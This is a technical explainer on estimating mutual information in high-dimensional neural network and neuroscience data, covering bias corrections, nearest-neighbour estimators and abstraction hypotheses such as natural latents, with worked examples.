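# Estimating Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Network Data

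## Mutual information and the abstraction claims stated in it

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as part of information theory, his mathematical account of communication. Neuroscientists use it to study what information the firing of nerve cells carries about a stimulus, biologists use it to work out which genes regulate which, and some image and text models train on objectives related to it. Unlike ordinary correlation, which measures only linear dependence, it captures every kind of statistical dependence.

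Mutual information also appears in theories about how neural networks work internally. Each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers from the input, called the activations (or representation) of that input. Several researchers have proposed that these vectors hold something like abstractions, short summaries that keep what matters about the input and drop the rest. Mutual information is the usual way to express how much they keep and drop. But testing such a proposal on a real network requires estimating mutual information from a finite sample of activations, each with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and this is very hard to do well.

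### Definitions, with a table worked by hand

Take a variable X that has the value x with probability p(x). Its entropy is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

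I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

An equivalent definition goes through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). This is the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding data from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. Mutual information is the divergence of the true joint distribution from the one that would hold if X and Y were independent:

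I(X;Y) = D(p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y))

The divergence is also useful on its own for evaluating abstractions. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, fixes a set of questions about a system and compares the true answers with the best guesses one could make from a summary alone. He calls the divergence between the two the summary's leakiness.

Suppose half of the pictures in a set show a dog, and one unit in a network fires on half of the dog pictures and on no others.

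| | Unit silent | Unit fires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Dog | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Before anyone looks at the unit, the uncertainty about whether the picture shows a dog is 1 bit. The unit fires a quarter of the time, and when it does, the picture must show a dog, so no uncertainty remains. When the unit is silent, the odds are two to one against a dog, and the entropy of a 2/3 to 1/3 split is 0.918 bits. So H(X|Y) is 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. The divergence formula gives the same figure, with one term per nonempty cell: ½ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂(2/3) + ¼ log₂ 2 = 0.2075 − 0.1462 + 0.25 = 0.3113. The logarithm in each term is the pointwise mutual information of that pair of values. It is +1 bit for "dog" with "fires", which occur together more often than chance, and about −0.58 bits for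 "dog" with "silent".

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information X and Y share once a third variable Z is known. It can be lower or higher than I(X;Y). If two people record the same fair coin toss, their records share 1 bit, but they share nothing once the toss is known. Two independent fair tosses share nothing, but knowing whether they matched raises their mutual information to 1 bit, because either toss then determines the other.

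### Three properties

Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent, so a true value of zero excludes dependence of any form.

Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible recoding of either variable. One can rescale a layer, rotate it or permute its units without changing its mutual information with the input. This allows a fair comparison between networks that represent the same content differently, but it also means that mutual information ignores how complicated the representation is. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, point out that one could shuffle the input patterns at random without changing the value, so the value alone does not distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what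 people intend), gives another example in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP. A system could encrypt its input, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally. The encrypted data in between would look like noise but keep all of its mutual information with the input.

The rest of this section relies mostly on the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which means that processing Y cannot add information about X. Each layer of a standard feed-forward network is a function of the layer before, so I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ I(X;T₃) and so on, where X is the input and T₁, T₂, T₃ are successive layers. The same inequalities hold for information about the correct label. In the example above, a later layer whose only input was the dog unit could hold at most 0.311 bits about the presence of a dog, whatever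 it computed.

### Why high dimension is hard

The sum is quick to compute from the table of joint probabilities, but in practice researchers have only samples. Since activations are vectors of real numbers, the table also becomes a probability density over a space of many dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a short argument for how many samples are then needed. Suppose each coordinate varies over a range A and the joint density has detail down to a scale a. Resolving that detail requires dividing every axis into A/a pieces. If X and Y have K coordinates in total, this gives (A/a)^K cells, and an accurate estimate needs far more samples than cells.

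Even when A/a is only 2, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ten coordinates give 1,024 cells, which is manageable, but a hundred give about 10³⁰. A pair of images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each, would give a number of cells about 1,850 digits long. This is the curse of dimensionality, and according to Abdelaleem and colleagues it often makes traditional methods fail above about ten total dimensions. The problem is worse if the variables are unbounded or if nobody knows in which coordinates the density is smooth.

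The argument assumes that the density can have fine detail in every direction at once, which may not hold for real data. If X and Y depend on each other through a few underlying variables, the difficulty of estimating their mutual information could depend on the number of those variables (the latent dimension) rather than the number of recorded coordinates (the ambient dimension). Abdelaleem and colleagues base their method on that possibility.

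### The claim that training discards input information

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and co-authors proposed in 1999, is a recipe for a good summary. Given an input X and a label Y to predict from it, choose the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth in bits about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby applied this to small networks during training. They plotted each layer's information about the input against its information about the label, a picture known as the information plane, and reported two phases. In a short opening phase the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer phase they lost information about the input, and the paper's explanation for why deep networks don't overfit (memorise their training examples and fail on new ones) rests largely on this loss.

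The inputs in their experiment were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, so H(X) was 12 bits. The label held about 1 bit of information and depended only on which of 64 groups the string belonged to. A layer's information about the input could therefore fall from 12 bits to 6 or fewer without any loss of information about the label.

The claim that a layer compresses its input requires I(X;T) to become small, or at least to shrink, during training while I(T;Y) stays large. The data processing inequality implies that a deeper layer in a given network holds no more information about the input than a shallower one, but it doesn't constrain how a single layer changes during training. The claim is therefore empirical, and whether networks in general compress remains in dispute. An estimator that underestimates I(X;T) late in training would create the appearance of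 compression. Evidence for compression has to include an upper bound on I(X;T), because a lower bound is consistent with the layer having kept all the information about the input.

### Natural abstractions and natural latents

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is primarily about the world rather than networks. In the AXRP interview he gives it three parts, which writers on the subject often call convergence, human-compatibility and abstractability. Convergence is the claim that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions that many kinds of minds will settle on. Human-compatibility is the guess that these are mostly the ones humans use. Abstractability, the part Wentworth works on mathematically, is the claim that these abstractions consist mostly of information that is relevant at a distance, and that only a little information about any small chunk of the world is relevant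 far away. A water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation.

The core of Wentworth's main early result, the telephone theorem, follows from the data processing inequality. If nested shells surround an object, and anything that reaches an outer shell must first cross the inner ones, then the mutual information between the object and each successive shell cannot increase. Because it also cannot drop below zero, it must level off, so only perfectly conserved information remains far from the object. The theorem does not show that this remainder is small. In the interview, Wentworth says that most information "presumably" does not survive.

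Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the idea into conditions that one could in principle check. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observed variables X₁ and X₂ but explain them by different latents, variables that neither agent observes. Each agent's latent must account for everything that ties X₁ to X₂. When can Alice be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob has chosen? Their answer is that she can exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions, each with a permitted error ε:

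- **Mediation.** The observed variables are independent given Λ. In approximate form, ε ≥ D(P(Λ,X) ‖ P(Λ) Πⱼ P(Xⱼ|Λ)). With two observed variables this divergence is simply I(X₁;X₂|Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each observed variable on its own determines Λ. In approximate form, ε ≥ H(Λ|Xᵢ) for every i.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and the two chunks are independent given the temperature.

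In the exact case, the theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, then Λ determines Λ′. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ′ computed from X₁ is independent of Λ′ computed from X₂. These are the same variable, and a variable is independent of itself only if it is constant, so Λ′ is constant for each value of Λ. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's natural latent is redundant, so hers is a function of his. The redundancy condition is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's must be a function of either one.

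When the conditions hold only approximately, H(Λ′|Λ) is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of each. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

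Each condition requires an error to be small, and the dog table shows how the two conditions can conflict. Let X₁ be the presence of a dog and X₂ the state of the unit. If Λ is the presence of a dog, mediation is perfect, but the redundancy error is H(X₁|X₂) = 0.689 bits. If Λ is the state of the unit, mediation is again perfect, but the redundancy error is 0.5 bits. If Λ is a constant, redundancy is perfect, but the mediation error is 0.311 bits, the full mutual information between the two variables. No exact natural latent exists here, because one exists only when the variables are independent given some feature that can be determined with certainty from either variable alone. The only such feature here is a constant, and the variables are not independent given a constant.

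The constant is worth a second look. It always passes redundancy, and its mediation error is always I(X₁;X₂), so for two variables that share almost nothing a constant counts as a natural latent. Small errors are therefore interesting only beside a large I(X₁;X₂). (For an exact natural latent, I(X₁;X₂) equals H(Λ).)

The redundancy condition is also stricter than it may look. The 2025 form requires any one Xᵢ to carry whatever all of them together carry about Λ, and it adds that the observed variables must determine Λ almost completely. A temperature or a coin's bias is a real number, and data that determine a real number only approximately leave infinitely many bits unknown, so the number would have to be rounded first to meet the condition as written. The coin calculation avoids this problem because a median is approximately a single bit.

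### The claim that different models share content

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and with different objectives, including image and text networks, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell cite this as evidence that convergence of concepts is common in practice. Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model places near which others and score the overlap, rather than measuring convergence in bits.

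Their theory uses mutual information in an idealised world of discrete events, where every observation, such as a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one with an event. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the inner product of two observations' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. Because a one-to-one recoding doesn't change probabilities, an image model and a text model should learn the same pairwise similarities.

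In terms of mutual information, the claim is that I(T_A;T_B) is large, where T_A and T_B are the activations of two models on matching inputs. To support this, one wants a lower bound. The data processing inequality also gives an upper bound, since the activations cannot share more information than the inputs do. Huh and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own alignment measure, and give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that a picture could hardly convey.

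If both models receive the same image, however, their mutual information can be large without any shared abstraction. Two networks that each preserve every pixel share the whole entropy of the image, even if one of them has encrypted it. Shared abstraction also requires that each model has dropped most of the input and that each representation nearly determines the other, so that H(T_A|T_B) and H(T_B|T_A) are both small. Read this way, the convergence claim needs an upper bound on mutual information, as the compression claim does.

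The LessWrong post *the natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence* uses John Maxwell's distinction between a "unique" version of the hypothesis, in which there is one definitive set of abstractions for both humans and AI systems, and a weaker "useful" version, in which there are few enough candidate abstractions that an AI system will probably have ours among its own. The unique version requires both of those conditional entropies to be small. The useful version requires only that H(C|T) be small, where C is a human concept and T is the model's activations, and the model may also hold any amount of other information.

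## Estimates from counts, and the corrections neuroscience developed

The most direct way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each pair of values occurs in the sample and put these frequencies into the formula in place of the true probabilities. This is the plug-in estimator. If n_xy of the N samples have the values x and y together, n_x have x and n_y have y, the estimate is

Î(X;Y) = Σ (n_xy/N) log (n_xy N / (n_x n_y))

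Continuous variables need binning first, which means dividing each range into intervals and recording only which interval each sample falls in. Neuroscientists have used counting for decades because it suits neurons, which send identical brief pulses called spikes. A recording cut into slices of a few milliseconds becomes a string of ones and zeros, and one can count how often each string follows each stimulus. But an experimenter can repeat a stimulus only a limited number of times, and most of the corrections below come from attempts to cope with limited data.

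By the data processing inequality, binned variables cannot share more information than the originals, so the true mutual information between the binned variables is a lower bound. An estimate of it from counts can exceed that bound, because counting introduces an error that grows with the number of bins. If the bins are so fine that no two samples share one on either axis, every occupied joint cell has a count of 1 and the formula returns log N for N samples, whatever the data. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, proved that the estimate converges to the true value if one refines the bins as data accumulate, provided that the number of joint cells grows more slowly than the number of samples and the bins are chosen without looking at the data.

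The problem remains even when there are no bins to choose. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) represents each input by the pattern of units it switches on in an artificial network, and counts how often each pattern occurs with each class label. Even at modest depth, almost every input can have its own pattern. The estimate then approaches the entropy of the labels whether or not the network has learned anything about the classes, and the paper reports that standard corrections do not fix this.

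### Why the estimate is wrong on average

Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average. The observed frequencies equal the true probabilities on average, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. For example, two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, which gives a plug-in entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit.

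Paninski shows that the shortfall is exactly the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from the true distribution. When the number of samples N is large, the shortfall is close to (K−1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of bins with nonzero probability. This formula dates to George Miller in 1955.

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and all three plug-in entropies are too low. The joint entropy usually has by far the most cells and so the largest shortfall, and because it enters with a minus sign, the estimate of mutual information is usually too high. Adding up the three terms gives

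bias ≈ (K_XY − K_X − K_Y + 1) / (2N) nats

where K_XY is the number of joint cells with nonzero probability. When every combination can occur, this becomes (K_X−1)(K_Y−1)/(2N). Take two independent variables with 30 bins each and 1,000 samples. The formula gives 29 × 29 / 2,000 = 0.42 nats, or 0.61 bits, of mutual information between variables that share none.

Even that is an underestimate, because the approximation behind the formula requires many samples per joint cell, and 1,000 samples over 900 cells put only about one in each. Paninski's expression for equally likely bins gives an average plug-in estimate of about 0.49 nats. With 100 samples the formula gives 4.2 nats, which is impossible, since neither variable has more than log 30 = 3.4 nats of entropy.

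The bias can also be zero or negative, and Paninski corrects earlier claims that it is always positive. If Y is a copy of X, only K of the K² joint cells can occur, and the bias is −(K−1)/(2N). In the earlier table of dogs and a unit that fires, three of the four cells are nonempty, and the first-order bias is zero.

The bias is easy to miss because it barely varies from one sample to the next. Paninski shows that, as the sample grows, the variance of these estimates becomes small long before the bias does, so the usual error bars can be narrow and centred on the wrong value. The bias also distorts comparisons. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, warn that a code based on exact spike times has many more possible responses than one based on spike counts, so it has a larger bias and can look more informative when it isn't. The same problem arises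 when comparing two layers of a network whose activations occupy different numbers of bins.

### Corrections that need nearly enough samples

The Miller-Madow correction adds the missing term back to each entropy:

Ĥ_MM = Ĥ + (K̂−1)/(2N)

Here K̂ is the number of bins that contain at least one sample. The correction is too small when many possible bins are still empty, because K̂ leaves them out.

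Panzeri and Treves apply the same expansion to information about a stimulus. For a set of stimuli s, they subtract

[Σ_s (R_s − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits

where R_s is the number of different responses that stimulus s can produce and R is the number across all stimuli. They estimate R_s with a Bayesian procedure, since a simple count of the observed responses comes out too low. The derivation assumes that every possible response to every stimulus occurs many times, and the correction becomes unreliable when that is false. In a simulation with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the uncorrected bias became negligible only at about 8,000 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response.

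The jackknife avoids counting bins. It recomputes the entropy N times, each time with one sample left out, and uses the change to estimate how the bias depends on the sample size:

Ĥ_JK = N Ĥ − ((N−1)/N) Σ_j Ĥ₍₋ⱼ₎

where Ĥ₍₋ⱼ₎ is the plug-in entropy without sample j. This removes the part of the bias proportional to 1/N, so it fails when the rest is large.

The table shows each method's average estimate, in nats, of the mutual information between the two independent 30-bin variables, calculated from Paninski's expressions for equally likely bins. The true value is zero.

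| | 1,000 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, uncorrected | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| Plug-in minus (K_X−1)(K_Y−1)/(2N) | 0.07 | −2.25 |
| Miller-Madow | 0.22 | 1.77 |
| Jackknife | 0.03 | 1.38 |

With about one sample per cell, the jackknife nearly works. With one sample per nine cells, no method in the table works, and a researcher who did not know the true answer would see no sign of the failure except the impossible negative value.

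Bias correction also adds variance. Ince and colleagues recommend it for comparing amounts of information between experiments, but they find the uncorrected estimate more powerful for testing whether two variables are related at all, provided the test compares it with a baseline that has the same bias.

### Shuffling

Shuffle subtraction measures the bias on the data themselves. One pairs the x values with the y values at random, which destroys any real dependence, computes the plug-in estimate again, repeats this many times and subtracts the average:

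Î_corrected = Î − mean(Î_shuffled)

*Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* uses 100 shuffles per cell to correct its estimates of the information that a cell's bursts of spikes convey about slow electrical rhythms in the brain. Some evidence suggests that the estimate from shuffled data behaves like the bias. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* simulates place cells (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot), for which the true information is known. The uncorrected estimate was too high and fell as the sample grew, and the shuffled estimate fell similarly.

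For independent variables, the shuffle correction is right on average, since shuffling doesn't change their joint distribution. With strong dependence, it can subtract far too much, because shuffled data can land in any of the K_X K_Y cells, while the real data may be confined to a few of them and have much less bias. Suppose Y is a copy of X, with 30 equally likely bins and 1,000 samples. The true mutual information is 3.40 nats and the plug-in estimate averages 3.39, but subtracting the shuffled average of 0.49 lowers it to 2.90. *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics* (2025) reports that its shuffling corrections overestimated the bias so much that they were useless for the method in question.

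A more refined version shuffles only within each stimulus. It leaves each neuron's relation to the stimulus intact but removes the correlations between neurons:

I_sh = H(R) − H_ind(R|S) + H_sh(R|S) − H(R|S)

H_sh is the entropy of the shuffled responses, and H_ind is the same quantity computed by multiplying the neurons' separate probabilities. With unlimited data the two are equal, so they cancel. With limited data H_ind has little bias, while H_sh has about as much as H(R|S), so subtracting one of those two from the other removes most of the error. On simulated data from eight neurons, Ince and colleagues found that this estimator combined with the Panzeri-Treves correction needed only about as many trials per stimulus as there were possible responses. The estimator works well when the neurons are weakly correlated, but when they are strongly correlated, the shuffled responses spread over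 many more patterns than the real ones and the two biases no longer match.

### Extrapolating to infinite data

Another approach doesn't require a formula for the bias at all. One computes the plug-in estimate on the full data and on smaller and smaller parts of them, plots the results against 1/N, and extends the curve to 1/N = 0. In 1998 Strong, Koberle and colleagues, in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, did this for a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, fitting

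S(N) = S₀ + S₁/N + S₂/N²

and taking S₀ as the entropy. The advantage over Miller-Madow is that the data determine the coefficient S₁, so nobody needs to know how many responses are possible or whether successive samples are independent.

Strong and colleagues cut the recording into 3-millisecond slices. For words of ten slices, the corrections were below one part in a thousand. They concluded that the neuron transmits about 78 bits per second about the moving pattern the fly was watching, roughly half the entropy of its spike train. For words of about 100 milliseconds, the second-order term became significant and the extrapolation was no longer reliable.

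They detected the breakdown by comparing the plug-in estimate with a lower bound on the entropy, −log₂ P_c, where P_c is the probability that two randomly chosen observations are identical. This bound is less sensitive to small samples than the plug-in estimate. At about 100 milliseconds the plug-in entropy fell below the bound, so it had to be wrong.

Extrapolation is still used. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) uses it to estimate the mutual information between pairs of neurons, with subsamples from 10% to 100% of the recording. As a check, it applies the same procedure to recordings shuffled in time and finds no pair with significant mutual information.

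### Counting coincidences

With 23 people and 365 possible birthdays, the chance that two people share a birthday is about even. Conversely, one can estimate the number of possibilities from how often samples repeat, which takes roughly as many samples as the square root of that number. The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) estimator extends this idea to non-uniform distributions.

It is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a prior over the unknown probabilities p₁, …, p_K. A common family of priors is

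P_β(p) ∝ Π pᵢ^(β−1)

When K is large, nearly all distributions drawn from this prior with any single β have almost the same entropy, so the prior largely determines the estimate before any data are collected. NSB averages over β with weights dS̄/dβ, where S̄(β) is the mean entropy under P_β. This weighting makes all entropies about equally likely beforehand. The estimate then depends mainly on the number of coincidences, which is the number of samples minus the number of different values among them.

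Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, in *Entropy and information in neural spike trains*, tested the NSB estimator on synthetic spike trains with 2³⁰ conceivable words and a true entropy of 13.57 bits. NSB was correct within its error bars at about 100 samples, while extrapolating the plug-in estimate became reliable at about 10,000. On real recordings from the fly, NSB gave stable estimates of entropies up to about 12 bits from 75 samples.

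The method fails when the data contain almost no repeats. It can also severely underestimate the entropy of a distribution with a long tail of rare values, though always by less than the plug-in estimator does. Because it estimates entropies, it is a poor choice when the mutual information is a small difference between two large entropies. This was not a problem in the fly, because the information was about half of the total entropy.

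### How many samples any count-based method needs

Paninski (2003) showed that these corrections fail if the number of samples N grows only in proportion to the number of bins K. The plug-in, Miller-Madow and jackknife estimates then all converge, with low variance, on a wrong value. When N is much smaller than K, the plug-in entropy is too low by about log(K/N) nats. Miller-Madow recovers half a nat of this and the jackknife recovers one. At one sample per thousand bins, they reduce the shortfall from about 6.9 nats to 6.4 and 5.9, respectively.

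Better estimators exist, but their advantage is limited. Paninski's *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples* (2004) proved that some estimator converges to the true entropy even when the ratio of samples to bins tends to zero, provided the ratio falls slowly enough. His earlier paper had shown that no estimator converges if the number of samples grows only as K^(1−α) for some α > 0, where K is the number of bins. Valiant and Valiant's *Estimating the Unseen* (2011) proved that a number of samples proportional to K/log K is enough to estimate the entropy to within a fixed error, and that no method can manage with fewer in the worst case. Its algorithm looks for a distribution that would produce about as many values seen once, twice and so on as the sample contains. The lower bound comes from pairs of distributions with very different entropies whose samples look alike. *Data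 Amplification* (2019) gives an estimator that, for every distribution, is as accurate with n samples as the plug-in estimator is with n log n.

Even with the logarithmic reduction, the 10³⁰ cells of the earlier hundred-coordinate example require about 10²⁸ samples. NSB did much better on spike trains because their distribution is far from the worst case. Whether the same is true of other data has to be checked separately for each new kind.

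Guarantees that hold for every distribution also require many samples, even when there are few bins. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals that need no assumptions about the distribution or the sample size. For a binary signal with one bit in ten flipped, whose true mutual information is 0.531 bits, 100,000 samples gave an interval 0.30 bits wide. A sharper version of the method reduced the width to 0.034 bits, compared with a best possible width of about 0.012. By the basic formula, guaranteeing the mutual information of two 30-bin variables to within 0.1 nats with 95% confidence would take about 36 million samples.

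### Thousands of neurons under an independence assumption

With enough neurons, counting whole response patterns is hopeless by any of these methods, and Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, replace it with a model. They assume that once the stimulus is known, the neurons fire independently of one another:

P(x|s) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ|s)

For K stimuli and M neurons that are each either active or silent, assuming that the neurons fire independently given the stimulus reduces the number of probabilities to estimate from K·2^M to K·M. Each is one neuron's firing rate for one stimulus, which repeated trials can measure. The sum over all response patterns still has far too many terms to compute, so Li and colleagues draw 10,000 random stimulus-response pairs from the model and average log[P(x|s)/P(x)] over them. The random error of this Monte Carlo estimate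 shrinks as one over the square root of the number of draws.

The firing rates are estimated from limited data, which leaves a bias that scales as K(M+1)/(2T), where T is the number of stimulus presentations. This bias grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than exponentially. Li and colleagues remove it by extrapolating from fractions of the data, as Strong and colleagues did, and find that the corrections are small. On synthetic neurons that obey the independence assumption, the method's estimates closely match the exact values.

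They then applied it to recordings of up to 11,523 neurons, using 32 equally likely stimuli or positions each time, which gives a stimulus entropy of 5 bits.

| Recording | Neurons | Needed to halve the uncertainty | Needed to come within 1% of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, striped gratings | 8,991 | 63 | 613 |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,523 | 71 | 513 |
| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 1,485 | 174 | not reached |

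The remaining uncertainty fell exponentially as Li and colleagues added neurons, in these recordings and in a fourth, of 53 neurons in a salamander's retina. They present this as confirming a theoretical prediction about conditionally independent neurons, but their estimates assume conditional independence, so some such decay was likely however real neurons behave.

The reliability of the estimates depends on how well the assumption fits the data. Li and colleagues checked the fit by comparing the correlations between neurons in each recording with those the model predicts. The match was good for the gratings, weaker for the natural images and only partial in the hippocampus. In the retina, the model missed strong correlations between neurons.

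Ignoring correlations between neurons can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose two neurons each fire half the time whatever the stimulus, but for one stimulus they always match, and for the other exactly one of them fires. Together they identify the stimulus perfectly, yet the independent model gives an estimate of zero. The error goes the other way when a hundred neurons all copy one noisy cell. They convey no more information than that cell does, but the model treats them as a hundred independent readings and overestimates. The figure for the retina is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information its neurons convey. The same caution would apply to a layer of an artificial network with the class label as the stimulus, since its units all compute from the same previous layer and probably vary together within a class.

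The Monte Carlo step works with any model that assigns a computable probability to each response, so it does not require independence. Li and colleagues name models that include correlations as the next step.

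## Estimates from nearest-neighbour distances

Counting requires a choice of bin width, and a width that suits a dense region is too fine for a sparse one. For real-valued data such as activations, the scale can instead come from the sample. A point's k-th nearest neighbour is close where the data are dense and far away where they are sparse, so the distance to it indicates the local density. Kozachenko and Leonenko based an entropy estimator on this idea in 1987, and the most widely used estimators of mutual information for continuous data build on it.

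### From distances to density

The entropy of a continuous variable is the average of −log μ(x), where μ is its probability density. To estimate it, draw a ball around each sample point xᵢ that just reaches its k-th neighbour, and call the ball's diameter ε(i). If there are N points, the ball should hold a share of about k/N of the total probability. The exact result, averaged over the possible positions of the other points, is

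E[log pᵢ] = ψ(k) − ψ(N)

where pᵢ is the probability inside the ball and ψ is the digamma function. It starts at ψ(1) = −0.577, grows by the rule ψ(m+1) = ψ(m) + 1/m, and is close to log m when m is large. (Logarithms in this section are natural, so the unit is the nat unless stated otherwise.)

The next step assumes that the density is constant inside the ball. Then pᵢ is the density times the ball's volume, c_d ε(i)^d, where d is the dimension and c_d is the volume of a ball of diameter 1. Solving for log μ(xᵢ) and averaging over the points gives the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator:

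Ĥ(X) = ψ(N) − ψ(k) + log c_d + (d/N) Σ log ε(i)

As Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, point out, constant density within the ball is the only approximation in the derivation.

### One neighbourhood for three entropies

Applying this formula separately to X, to Y and to the pair would give errors that do not cancel when the results are combined as H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). A neighbour in the joint space has to be close in both x and y, so the k-th neighbour there is farther away than the k-th neighbour in x alone. The three estimates would therefore use balls of different sizes and have errors of different sizes.

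Kraskov and colleagues use the same distance for all three. They define the distance between two pairs as the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y, and find each point's k-th neighbour by that measure. Then they count n_x, the number of other points strictly closer than this in x, whatever their y, and n_y in the same way. The entropy of X uses n_x + 1 in place of k, and the entropy of Y uses n_y + 1. The terms containing ε(i) and the volumes drop out, which leaves

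Î(X;Y) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

where the angle brackets denote an average over the points. If x and y are closely related, points that are near in x are usually near in y as well, so the counts stay close to k and the estimate is high. If they are independent, many points that are near in x are far away in y, and the larger counts pull the estimate down.

Here is the calculation for five points, with k = 1.

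| Point (x, y) | Nearest neighbour | Distance | n_x | n_y | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 2) | B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.083 |
| B (3, 0) | A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.083 |
| C (10, 9) | D | 8 | 2 | 2 | −0.917 |
| D (15, 17) | E | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.083 |
| E (19, 14) | D | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.083 |

A and B differ by 3 in x and 2 in y, so their distance is 3. No point is strictly within 3 of A in x, and only B is in y. A's contribution is therefore ψ(1) + ψ(5) − ψ(1) − ψ(2) = 1.506 − 0.423 = 1.083. C's nearest neighbour is far away, and two points lie strictly within that distance of C in x and two in y. The average over all five points is 0.683 nats, or 0.99 bits, but five points are far too few for a reliable estimate.

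For larger samples, the method works well in low dimension. On correlated Gaussian variables, Kraskov and colleagues found that, except at very large sample sizes, its systematic errors were about ten times smaller than those of the best earlier algorithm, which used adaptive bins. On independent variables, the estimate was zero up to random error in every case they tried. They conjecture that this holds generally but have no proof.

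A small k reduces systematic error, because the density is closer to constant within a small neighbourhood, but it increases random error, because the counts fluctuate more. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 for most purposes, and up to half the sample size for a test of independence, where only the random error matters. Their variant, which replaces the square around each point with the smallest rectangle containing the k neighbours, has smaller systematic errors and slightly larger random ones. They prefer it in very high dimension.

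The derivation assumes that no two points coincide. Data recorded with few digits violate this, and the usual fix is to add noise of around 10⁻¹⁰. Repeated values can also be a real feature of the data, as with class labels. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) adapts the neighbour approach to such data and to conditional mutual information, the quantity used in the mediation condition for natural latents.

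### Strong dependence

Four of the five points in the table contribute 1.083 nats, and no arrangement of five points could make any contribution larger. The k-th neighbour lies on the edge of the square, so one of the two counts includes it and the other doesn't, while both include the k − 1 closer neighbours. The counts are therefore at least k − 1 and k, and the estimate can never exceed

ψ(N) − ψ(k+1)

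which is a little less than log N. True mutual information has no such ceiling.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, derived a sample requirement from a ceiling of this kind. For two scalar variables with mutual information I, an estimate within ε of the truth requires

N ≥ C exp(I − ε) + 1, with C = exp(−(k−1)/k)

At k = 1, estimating 20 bits of mutual information to within 0.1 nats takes at least 950,000 samples, and each additional bit doubles that number. In simulations, the number of samples needed was larger and grew at the same exponential rate.

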